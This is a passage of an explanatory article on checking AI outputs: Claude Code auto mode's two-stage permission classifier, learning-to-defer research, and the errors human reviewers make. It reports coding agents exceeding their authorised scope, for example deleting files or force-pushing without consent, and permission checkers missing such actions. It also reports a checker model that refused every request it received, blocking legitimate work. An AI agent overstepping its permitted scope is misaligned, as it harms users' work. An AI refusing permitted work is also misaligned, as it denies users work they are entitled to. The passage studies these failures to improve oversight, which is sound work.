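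### A second look at flagged actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, nobody reads an action that passes, so a miss can result in someone's work being deleted. After a false alarm, the agent usually only has to retry once. Anthropic tuned the first stage to keep misses low and allow many false alarms, which is the opposite of OSVerify's trade-off. It did this through instructions and testing, without setting a formal cap on the miss rate.

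The second stage, which sees only the flagged actions, then reverses much of that choice. It gets the same information as the first stage but with instructions to reason carefully. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 also cover 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere:

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate, real dangerous actions | Miss rate, artificial data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
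| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Let f₁ and m₁ be the first stage's false alarm and miss rates. Suppose the second stage upholds a share g of the false alarms it receives and wrongly releases a share h of the dangerous actions. The rates for the whole system are

f = f₁g

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)h.

Since g can't exceed 1 and h can't be negative, the second stage can't raise the false alarm rate or lower the miss rate. A dangerous action that passes the first stage never reaches the second, so even a perfect second stage would leave the miss rate at 6.6%. Anthropic's figures imply that g is about 5% and h about 11%. The second stage therefore clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught.

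OSVerify has the same limitation, because its validator can't confirm an error that the proposer never lists. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the useful errors it received, so training the validator brought no improvement. Only a better proposer could have lowered the miss rate much further.

Rechecking the actions that passed the first stage could recover misses but would add false alarms. It would also require more than 9,000 careful checks per 10,000 actions, compared with about 850 for rechecking only the flagged ones.

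The trade is more worthwhile when dangerous actions are rarer. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The second stage then removes about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss, so it does more good than harm unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 of the 10,000 were dangerous, that threshold would fall to about 77 times.

Some misses, such as one that leads to the loss of a production database, could easily do more harm than 780 retries. But the first stage alone would block about one sound action in twelve, and many users might turn it off. Anthropic considers the full system a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully review every action.

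### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried different prompts to fix this but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

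Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much permission checking depends on what the user says. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, whose instructions left the permitted scope unclear. Claude Code's checker did barely better than chance, passing 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the scope in the answer key and blocking 19 of 52 permitted ones.

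In 132 of the 143 cases where an agent exceeded its scope, the rule it broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked for the removal of old files without saying that only their own files could go. The researchers then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

| Checker | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, scope stated |
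|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter threshold or a second stage lowers one error rate by raising the other. Here, better information lowered both. The new statements came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be. The samples were also small, and the verdicts varied between rounds. Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 misses in three rounds on the same 24 actions with the original requests.

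Some errors remained even when the scope was clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier search. Claude Code strips those results from the checker's input to keep out hostile instructions, so the checker may not be able to tell whose job it is. In tests with several models under a common procedure, stating the scope reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the search results reduced it to 2%. Without a stated scope, the search results didn't help overall.

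Codex had a different weakness. In one run with the scope stated, its checker rated 30 of the out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them. In its reasons, the checker usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

The same study accidentally showed what happens when the second stage fails. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's checker model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict, so the system was effectively using only the first stage. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

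### Actions that skip the checker

Claude Code also allows some actions without running the classifier, including most file edits inside the project folder, which users can inspect and undo with version control. These exemptions act as a screening stage before the classifier, so any dangerous action they let through is a miss.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on the same 128 tasks with an earlier version of auto mode. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the other 160, the classifier's miss rate was 70.3% and its false alarm rate was 31.9%. Including the exempt edits raised the miss rate to 81.0%. On file-cleanup tasks it was 92.9%, because agents that couldn't find the expected command often edited the underlying files instead.

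These rates are much higher than Anthropic's 17% because the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. They are a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use, but they show that a system can have a higher miss rate than its classifier.

### Later results and the human fallback

Anthropic has since reported lower miss rates on other tests. In August 2026, it wrote that auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with paid testers. It also worked with the safety company Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version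 had caught.

The two tests covered different kinds of danger than the 52 real actions did, so their miss rates of 11% and 7% don't show that the original 17% has fallen. The tests also came without a new false alarm rate. Because a checker can catch more attacks by blocking more actions, we need both rates to tell whether it has become better at distinguishing attacks from safe actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. These rates are closer to the outcome that matters, but a model graded the harm, and users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different work.

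According to *permission modes*, Anthropic's product documentation, auto mode still calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and resumes once the user approves the action. When Claude Code ran with no user to ask, the original version of auto mode ended the run. In the current version, the agent keeps working but the action stays blocked.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would perform about 5,000 sound actions on average before reaching 20 false alarms. But false alarms can come in clusters, because a classifier that doesn't recognize a company's servers may block every attempt to use them. The fallback lets a person settle these cases and can stop an agent that keeps trying something dangerous. It doesn't catch misses, because an action that the classifier wrongly passes doesn't count towards either limit. To find misses, people would still have to audit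 allowed actions, including those that never reached the classifier.

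## Learning to defer: comparing the model with the reviewer

A confidence threshold sends people the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong, but people may do even worse on some of those cases. Learning to defer trains a rule that estimates how likely the model and the reviewer are to be right, and hands over a case only when the reviewer would probably do better. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the approach in 2018.

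### Two kinds of case

Suppose a platform has to check 100 blurred images and 100 posts in local slang, and has time for 100 human reviews. The images are hard for everyone, while the reviewers know the slang well:

| | Model right | Reviewer right | Errors if the model decides | Errors if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | 70% | 60% | 30 | 40 |
| Local slang | 90% | 99% | 10 | 1 |

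A confidence threshold would send the images to the reviewers because the model is less sure of them. The reviewers would make 40 errors on the images and the model would make 10 on the slang, for a total of 50, compared with 40 if the model handled everything alone. A deferral rule would send the reviewers the slang instead, reducing the total to 31.

The benefit of deferring a case is the reviewer's chance of being right minus the model's. The earlier formula for the value of a review gives the same result when reviews are free and every error counts as a loss of 1.

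If reviewers were equally accurate on every case, deferral would help most where the model was least certain, and a confidence threshold would work as well as learning to defer. Learning to defer is therefore useful when reviewers' accuracy varies between cases in a way the system can predict.

### The loss and the best rule

Let x be what the system can see of a case, y the right answer, a(x) the model's answer and h the reviewer's answer. Let d(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if the model decides. The system's error rate, or deferral loss, is

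E[(1 − d(x))·1{a(x) ≠ y} + d(x)·1{h ≠ y}],

where E is the average over all cases and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the reviewer's errors on the rest.

The best possible rule, known as the Bayes-optimal rule, is to defer when

P(h = y | x) > max over k of P(y = k | x).

The right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the highest accuracy any model can achieve from x alone. A reviewer can still do better by knowing something that isn't in x, such as what a customer said on the phone.

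Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, also allow for different costs and a charge for asking the reviewer. For a checker, let p be the chance that an output is faulty, and let m_h and f_h be the reviewer's own miss rate and false alarm rate on outputs like this one. With the costs used earlier, the two options cost

- min{p·C_miss, (1 − p)·C_alarm} if the checker decides
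- r + p·m_h·C_miss + (1 − p)·f_h·C_alarm if the reviewer decides.

The system should defer when the second cost is lower. In the earlier example, where a review cost 1, a miss 100 and a false alarm 5, a perfect reviewer was the best option for fault probabilities from 1% to 80%. If the reviewer misses 20% of faults and wrongly rejects 2% of sound outputs, that range shrinks to between about 1.4% and 16%. At a fault probability of 50%, blocking the output costs 2.5 on average, while asking this reviewer costs about 11 because of the faults they miss.

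### Training the rule

A developer could train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the reviewer is right, and compare the two models' estimates. With enough data and flexible enough models, this gives the best deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag instead train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that training can focus the classifier on the cases it won't pass to the reviewer.

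The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts errors. A small change to the model's parameters usually leaves the count the same, so training gets no signal about which way to move. Developers therefore minimise a smoother function, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more possible answer:

1. The network produces a score for each of the K possible answers and one for deferring.
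2. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Call them s₁ to s_K for the answers and s_d for deferral.
3. For each training case, the loss is −log s_y − 1{h = y}·log s_d, where s_y is the share of the right answer.
4. After training, the system defers when s_d is at least as large as the largest answer share.

If the reviewer got a training case wrong, only the first term remains, and training raises the share of the right answer and lowers the share of every other option, including deferral. If the reviewer got it right, training pushes toward higher shares for both the right answer and deferral.

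To see why this leads to the best rule, let η_k be the probability that answer k is right for cases that look like x, and let P be the probability that the reviewer is right. The average loss on these cases is lowest when

s_k = η_k / (1 + P) and s_d = P / (1 + P).

Both shares have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing P with the largest η_k. For the blurred images, the shares are 0.7/1.6 = 0.44 for the model's answer and 0.6/1.6 = 0.38 for deferral, so the model decides. For the slang, they are 0.9/1.99 = 0.45 and 0.99/1.99 = 0.50, so the reviewer decides.

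The surrogate is Bayes-consistent, meaning that minimising it would also minimise the deferral loss if training had unlimited data and could choose among all possible functions. Bayes-consistency doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are accurate in practice, which matters when a team wants to use them in a cost formula. The reviewer's estimated chance of being right is s_d/(1 − s_d), which exceeds 100% if an imperfectly trained network gives deferral a share s_d above one half. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick pointed out this problem in 2022 and proposed a surrogate that trains a separate yes-or-no score for each answer and for deferral.

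### When the model can't learn everything

Real models can represent only some functions, and Bayes-consistency gives no guarantee for such models. Suppose 70 of 100 cases are invoices, which the reviewer always gets right, and 30 are contracts, which the reviewer gets right half the time. A simple classifier can learn to get either 80% of the invoices or all of the contracts right, but it can only guess on the other kind. Trained alone, it will learn the invoices, because that gives 71 right answers instead of 65. The reviewer is still better on invoices, so the system defers those to the reviewer and makes about 15 errors on the contracts. If the classifier had learned the contracts instead, the system would make no errors.

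Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate can have the same problem. When the reviewer is right, the surrogate's loss is −log s_y − log s_d, which is lowest when both shares are 50%. Training therefore still pushes the classifier to learn cases that the reviewer could handle. The researchers added an adjustable weight that reduces this push, but developers must find a good value by trial and error.

In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) built an artificial problem in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors. None of the earlier methods they tested found a good pair. They also proved that, even when a perfect pair exists, no fast algorithm can always find one with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Without deferral, a fast algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier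 whenever one exists.

They offered two ways forward. For moderately sized problems, an exact optimisation program can find the best linear pair and can also cap the share of cases deferred, which lets a team enforce its review budget. For larger ones, they proposed the loss

−2 log(s_y + 1{h = y}·s_d).

When the reviewer is right, this loss can fall to zero if the network puts its whole share on deferral, so the classifier no longer has to learn that case as well. The loss is realizable-consistent: if the chosen class of models contains a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors, minimising the loss gives such a pair, though finding the minimum may still be hard.

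Mozannar and colleagues couldn't determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that it is. The paper also gives losses that keep both guarantees when the penalty for deferring varies between cases, for example because some reviews take longer. The results cover only the case of one reviewer.

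With several reviewers, the best rule gives each case to the model or reviewer most likely to be right. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when one expert is the best choice for most cases. A trained rule may then send nearly everything to that expert, including cases that specialists would handle better. The paper's method requires different margins of confidence for different experts, which stops the most common choice from dominating. In a test on exam questions, it sent more of them to small, cheap language models when those were good enough. The experts in the paper's framework are fixed, already trained models, so the results don't show how well the method would work with people.

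### Unequal costs and limited hours

Choosing the best reviewer separately for each case fails when reviewers have limited time. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of being right about the first of two cases and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Ana is better at both but has time for only one. If she takes the first case and Ben takes the second, the expected number of right decisions is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.80.

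*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system designed to solve this problem for fraud detection. One model estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent, and a second estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each analyst's workload limit. Training the second model requires only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a company's records usually contain.

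During training, both models give more weight to cases where an error would be expensive. The optimisation program then adds up the resulting probabilities without weighting them by the cost of an error in each case, so when time is short, the assignment may differ slightly from the one with the lowest expected cost.

The researchers tested DeCCaF on artificial applications to open a bank account, about 1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided the flagged ones between a classifier and nine simulated analysts whose error rates depended on the features of the application. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts when a false alarm costs 5.7% as much as a miss, in units of one miss:

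| | Alert model with 5% false alarms | Alert model with 15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides everything | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across six scenarios with different costs and alert rates, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It clearly beat the earlier deferral method in five of them. The comparison was inconclusive in the sixth, which combined the lower alert rate with the lowest cost for false alarms, and DeCCaF did no better there than random assignment. At that false-alarm cost, the estimates of which decisions the analysts would get right were worse than chance.

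The classifier had to take about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, so the experiment measured how well DeCCaF matched cases to decision-makers, not how much human work it could save. Neither the classifier nor the analysts reviewed applications that the alert model hadn't flagged, so better assignment couldn't catch any fraud among them.

Alves and colleagues trained their classifier on all cases instead of letting it specialise. A specialised classifier performs worst on the cases it normally defers, which is a problem when reviewers are on holiday and it has to decide those cases too. This is a good reason to prefer separate training when staffing is unpredictable, even if joint training would give fewer errors when reviewers are available.

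### Queues and delays

A daily limit doesn't capture the cost of waiting. A harmful post does damage while it sits in a review queue, and reviewing it after everyone has seen it achieves little. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied how a platform should decide which posts to send for review when the numbers of posts and available reviewers change over time.

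They showed that a fixed threshold can fail badly. In their example, one post arrives in each period, and the only reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in that time. An ideal schedule would have half the posts reviewed immediately and accept the expected harm from the other half. If the platform sends no posts to the reviewer, the harm is twice as high. If it sends every post, the queue keeps growing until most reviews come too late, and the harm is at least a third higher than the ideal. In the worst case, a fixed threshold that doesn't send everything does no better than sending nothing, because it may exclude every post that arrives and leave the reviewer idle.

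Their alternative sends a post to review only if the harm that a review would prevent, multiplied by a constant, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting. If posts stay in circulation four times as long, the extra harm compared with the ideal can quadruple under a fixed threshold, but its upper limit only about doubles under this rule. In simulations where the number of reviewers rose and fell, the rule stayed close to the ideal. It did much better than a method that adjusted to the expected number of posts and reviewers but ignored the actual queue.

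Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, applied similar reasoning to language models. Their system defers a question when the expected penalty for a wrong answer is higher than the penalty for the review plus the delay it causes for later questions. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue, and the expert had a 35% chance of completing a review in each round. Without the waiting penalty, the system would defer whenever the model was less than 75% likely to be right. With it, the cut-off is never above about 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows. A party that floods the queue could therefore lower the chance that anyone reviews its later outputs.

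Both systems learn the model's accuracy only from the cases they defer, so they can keep repeating a mistake. In an example by Lykouris and Weng, a backlog of text posts builds up before the first videos arrive, and 95% of the videos are harmful. A standard learning method keeps selecting from the longer text queue, so it almost certainly never has a video reviewed and leaves all of them online. The researchers solved this by prioritizing one post at a time from a category that the system has too little data on.

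Saketos and colleagues instead assume that the model is as inaccurate as the evidence so far plausibly allows. This sends more questions to the expert at first and fewer as evidence accumulates. They measured the model's confidence by how often 20 of its answers agreed. On a set of medical exam questions, this measure was almost useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time. Treating the level of agreement as the true chance of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best variant of their method. On two sets of mathematics questions, where agreement was a better guide, treating it this way worked fairly well.

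Both studies assume that reviewers are always right. DeCCaF allows for reviewers' errors but not for waiting times. A team whose reviewers make mistakes and are overloaded would therefore have to combine methods that these researchers tested separately.

### Missing labels and changing reviewers

To train a deferral rule, a team needs cases with both the right answer and the reviewer's decision. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the experts' answers are available for the training cases and that the experts' behaviour doesn't change. Having every reviewer judge every training case would be expensive. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), DeSalvo and colleagues reduced the cost in 2025 by asking only some of the experts about each case.

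A company's records become less useful once it starts using a deferral rule. Alves and colleagues could train on one decision per case because their simulated history assigned alerts to analysts at random. If a deferral rule instead gives Ana only the hardest cases, her record will look worse than Ben's, and the team will learn nothing new about how she handles easy ones. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases. The team can use these to compare analysts fairly and to retrain the model, just as it uses an audit sample for the checker.

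A reviewer's accuracy also changes during the day, for example as they tire. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) account for this with a network that uses how far into the session the reviewer is and whether their most recent checked decision was right. They tested it on image labelling, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of three real people. The system's accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.7% for the person whose performance changed most, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the steadiest.

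Most of this gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Removing all feedback about the reviewer's recent decisions reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. But the system gets feedback only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it may not detect when the reviewer has recovered.

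When Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, close to those in the simulation, although the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. The method also did well with a simulated radiologist reading chest X-rays. But the researchers had exaggerated the changes in accuracy over the week to make the methods easier to compare, so the improvement is probably larger than a hospital would see.

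*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with groups of reviewers that can change over time. In an image-labelling test, its method learned to send images to the more suitable experts. It beat a rule that chose an expert at random whenever the model's confidence was below 50%, but the rule is so simple that this is weak evidence for the method.

### Tests with real reviewers

An early medical test was CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It works alongside an existing diagnostic AI and uses three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. From these it learns whether the AI or the clinicians are more reliable at each score. It doesn't need the images, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product without access to its inner workings.

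On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers with arbitration, at the same miss rate, and would have reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% with three of the five commercial AI systems tested. These figures are better evidence than results from simulated reviewers because they use clinicians' recorded decisions, but CoDoC's decisions did not affect any patient's care.

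The large Swedish and Spanish screening trials that followed did affect patients' care, but they divided examinations by the AI's score without estimating at which scores radiologists would do better than the AI. Their results support using AI scores to direct radiologists' work, but the trials didn't test whether a learned comparison with the radiologists would improve on fixed cut-offs.

Most research on learning to defer still relies on simulated reviewers or on answers that people gave for another purpose:

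| Study | Who the reviewers were |
|---|---|
| CoDoC | Clinicians, through their past decisions |
| Mozannar and Sontag | Simulated experts, some based on real people's image labels |
| Alves and colleagues | Nine simulated fraud analysts |
| Lykouris and Weng | Simulated moderators who were always right |
| Saketos and colleagues | The answer keys of question sets |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Real people's image labels, pooled into three "experts" with added errors |
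| Mou and colleagues | Simulated reviewers, plus the recorded answers of three real people |

Even the real answers came from people who weren't working under the deferral rule. The clinicians in the CoDoC data read ordinary mixes of cases, and the image labellers didn't know that a system might later pass them only selected images. Reviewers who receive only difficult cases, or who know that the model has deferred them, may work more slowly or make different mistakes. If so, the rule will rely on estimates of reviewer accuracy that no longer hold once it is in use.

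## The reviewer's own errors

Reviewers have a miss rate and a false alarm rate, as checkers do. Both rates depend on which outputs reviewers see, how many they have already read and what they know about the AI's verdict. Changing the review rule therefore changes the reviewers' accuracy.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, write the share of cases that a human-AI system gets right as

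c·a + (1 − c)·a_h,

where c is the coverage, a is the model's accuracy on the cases it decides, and a_h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. To reach a target Y, reviewers need an accuracy of at least (Y − c·a)/(1 − c). If the model decides 70% of cases with 90% accuracy and the target is 88%, they must get 83% of their cases right. Reviewers who get 90% of ordinary cases right may still fall short, because the rule sends them unusual ones.

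### Approving an agent's commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment comparing people with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who approved or rejected the agent's commands. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the classifier blocked 89%:

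| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A team estimating the value of reviewing passed outputs should therefore use the reviewers' catch rate on faults the checker missed, which may be much lower than their overall rate.

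The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit could explain the drop. Some of it could also be because testers who approved everything quickly got through more prompts.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But if the testers also rejected about 3% of safe commands, their late catch rate of 5% was barely better than rejecting commands at random. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything automatically, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a fault.

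Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command than most users do, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic didn't report how often they rejected safe commands, so the study measures only one of their two types of error, approving bad commands.

### The errors a strict checker leaves

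Face-recognition software declares a match when the similarity score of two photos exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are pairs of people who look very alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well 801 untrained volunteers could spot them. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs showing the same person, without seeing the software's verdict. The pairs of different people came from three ranges of similarity scores:

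| Software's false match rate in this range | False matches that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% |

Edakoth and colleagues write that detection fell by more than half at the strictest setting, but in their figures the share of false matches that reviewers caught fell only from about 91% to 79%, while the miss rate more than doubled.

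Far fewer false matches still get accepted at the stricter setting, even though reviewers miss a larger share of them. In a million comparisons of different people, a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, and reviewers with these miss rates would accept about 90 of them. A rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce 10 false matches, and reviewers would accept about two.

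Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. If 10 of 1,000 matches were false, reviewers would catch about 8 of them and wrongly reject about 330 true ones. In practice they would probably reject fewer true matches, because the researchers chose especially difficult pairs. The volunteers also saw three times as many pairs of different people as pairs of the same person, which may have encouraged them to answer "different".

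Reviewers' error rates also depended on the software. At the strictest setting, reviewers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the fourth, even though the algorithms were similarly accurate on their own. A team choosing between equally accurate checkers should therefore test how easily its reviewers can spot each one's errors.

### When faults are rare

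People miss targets more often when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a change in how people decide, not in how well they can see. They want more evidence before they report a target, which usually also means fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner.

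Experts are also affected. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared clinicians' readings of mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, with readings during what appeared to be normal work, where 1% did. Clinicians missed cancers at the 1% rate that readers found in the laboratory.

An AI checker makes faults more common among the outputs it flags and rarer among those it passes. With the lenient checker from the earlier example, 25% of flagged outputs are faulty but only 0.4% of passed ones are. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be strongest when people audit passed outputs. If auditors overlook 30% of the faults in the outputs they read, a team would on average estimate that the checker had missed 28 faults when it had missed 40.

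The closest test with an AI-sorted queue found the opposite pattern, however. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first showed that deferral rules can send people a very uneven mix of cases. On a set of chest X-rays, three rules that deferred about 10% of all cases sent people 38–48% of those in the rarer class. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies, drawn from those a deferral rule had passed on, as smooth or not smooth. They varied the mix between groups:

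| Mix of pictures | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on other galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| Half smooth | 72% | about 78% |
| 10% smooth | 79% | about 65% |

People did worse on whichever kind was more common. If faults had been the rare kind, people would have caught more of them and raised more false alarms than with an even mix. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more balanced set and became suspicious of giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, participants who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong.

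Reviewers' expectations may explain the conflicting results. Pesenti and colleagues didn't tell participants how common targets were or whether their answers were right. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback, from which they could learn that targets were rare. Telling people how common targets are can have the same effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells and knew how common they were in each block of images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

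A majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. A vote helps when most people are right, but here most were wrong. Adding reviewers therefore won't fix the problem if they are all reluctant to report a fault.

### How the AI's confidence affects checking

People may check less carefully when the AI seems sure of its answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this by paying people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and GPT-4o, now an old model, gave them a calibrated probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave a probability of 50%.

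Despite checking less, people also trusted the AI too little. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements people rated as definitely false, 29% were true.

In the second stage, about 2,000 people each worked under five different policies:

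| Who decides, and what people see | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's help | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides the clear cases, people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
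| AI decides the clear cases, people don't see its probability on the rest | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided alone. The AI would have been right 73.3% of the time without human help, so letting people overrule it on everything made the results slightly worse. People were useful where the AI was unsure, and when it gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time.

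Reviewers may also rely on what they hear about the AI's overall error rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of how much checking is worthwhile. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Let q be the chance that a draft contains an error, c the cost of missing one and R the cost of repairing it, both in minutes. The best checking time is

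κ × ln[q(c − R)/κ],

or zero if this is negative. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, a reviewer should spend about 18 minutes on a draft with a 30% chance of an error. A reviewer who believed the chance was only 3% would spend about 6 minutes. The share of drafts that went out with an error would rise from 0.85% to 8.5%.

Lijo tested the idea with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results may not apply to people. The reviewer could look up each of the nine figures in a financial brief, and its instructions gave the costs of checking and of missing an error. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped.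 In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Their study draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It describes how people work with agents but does not measure how many errors users miss.

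### When a longer queue catches fewer faults

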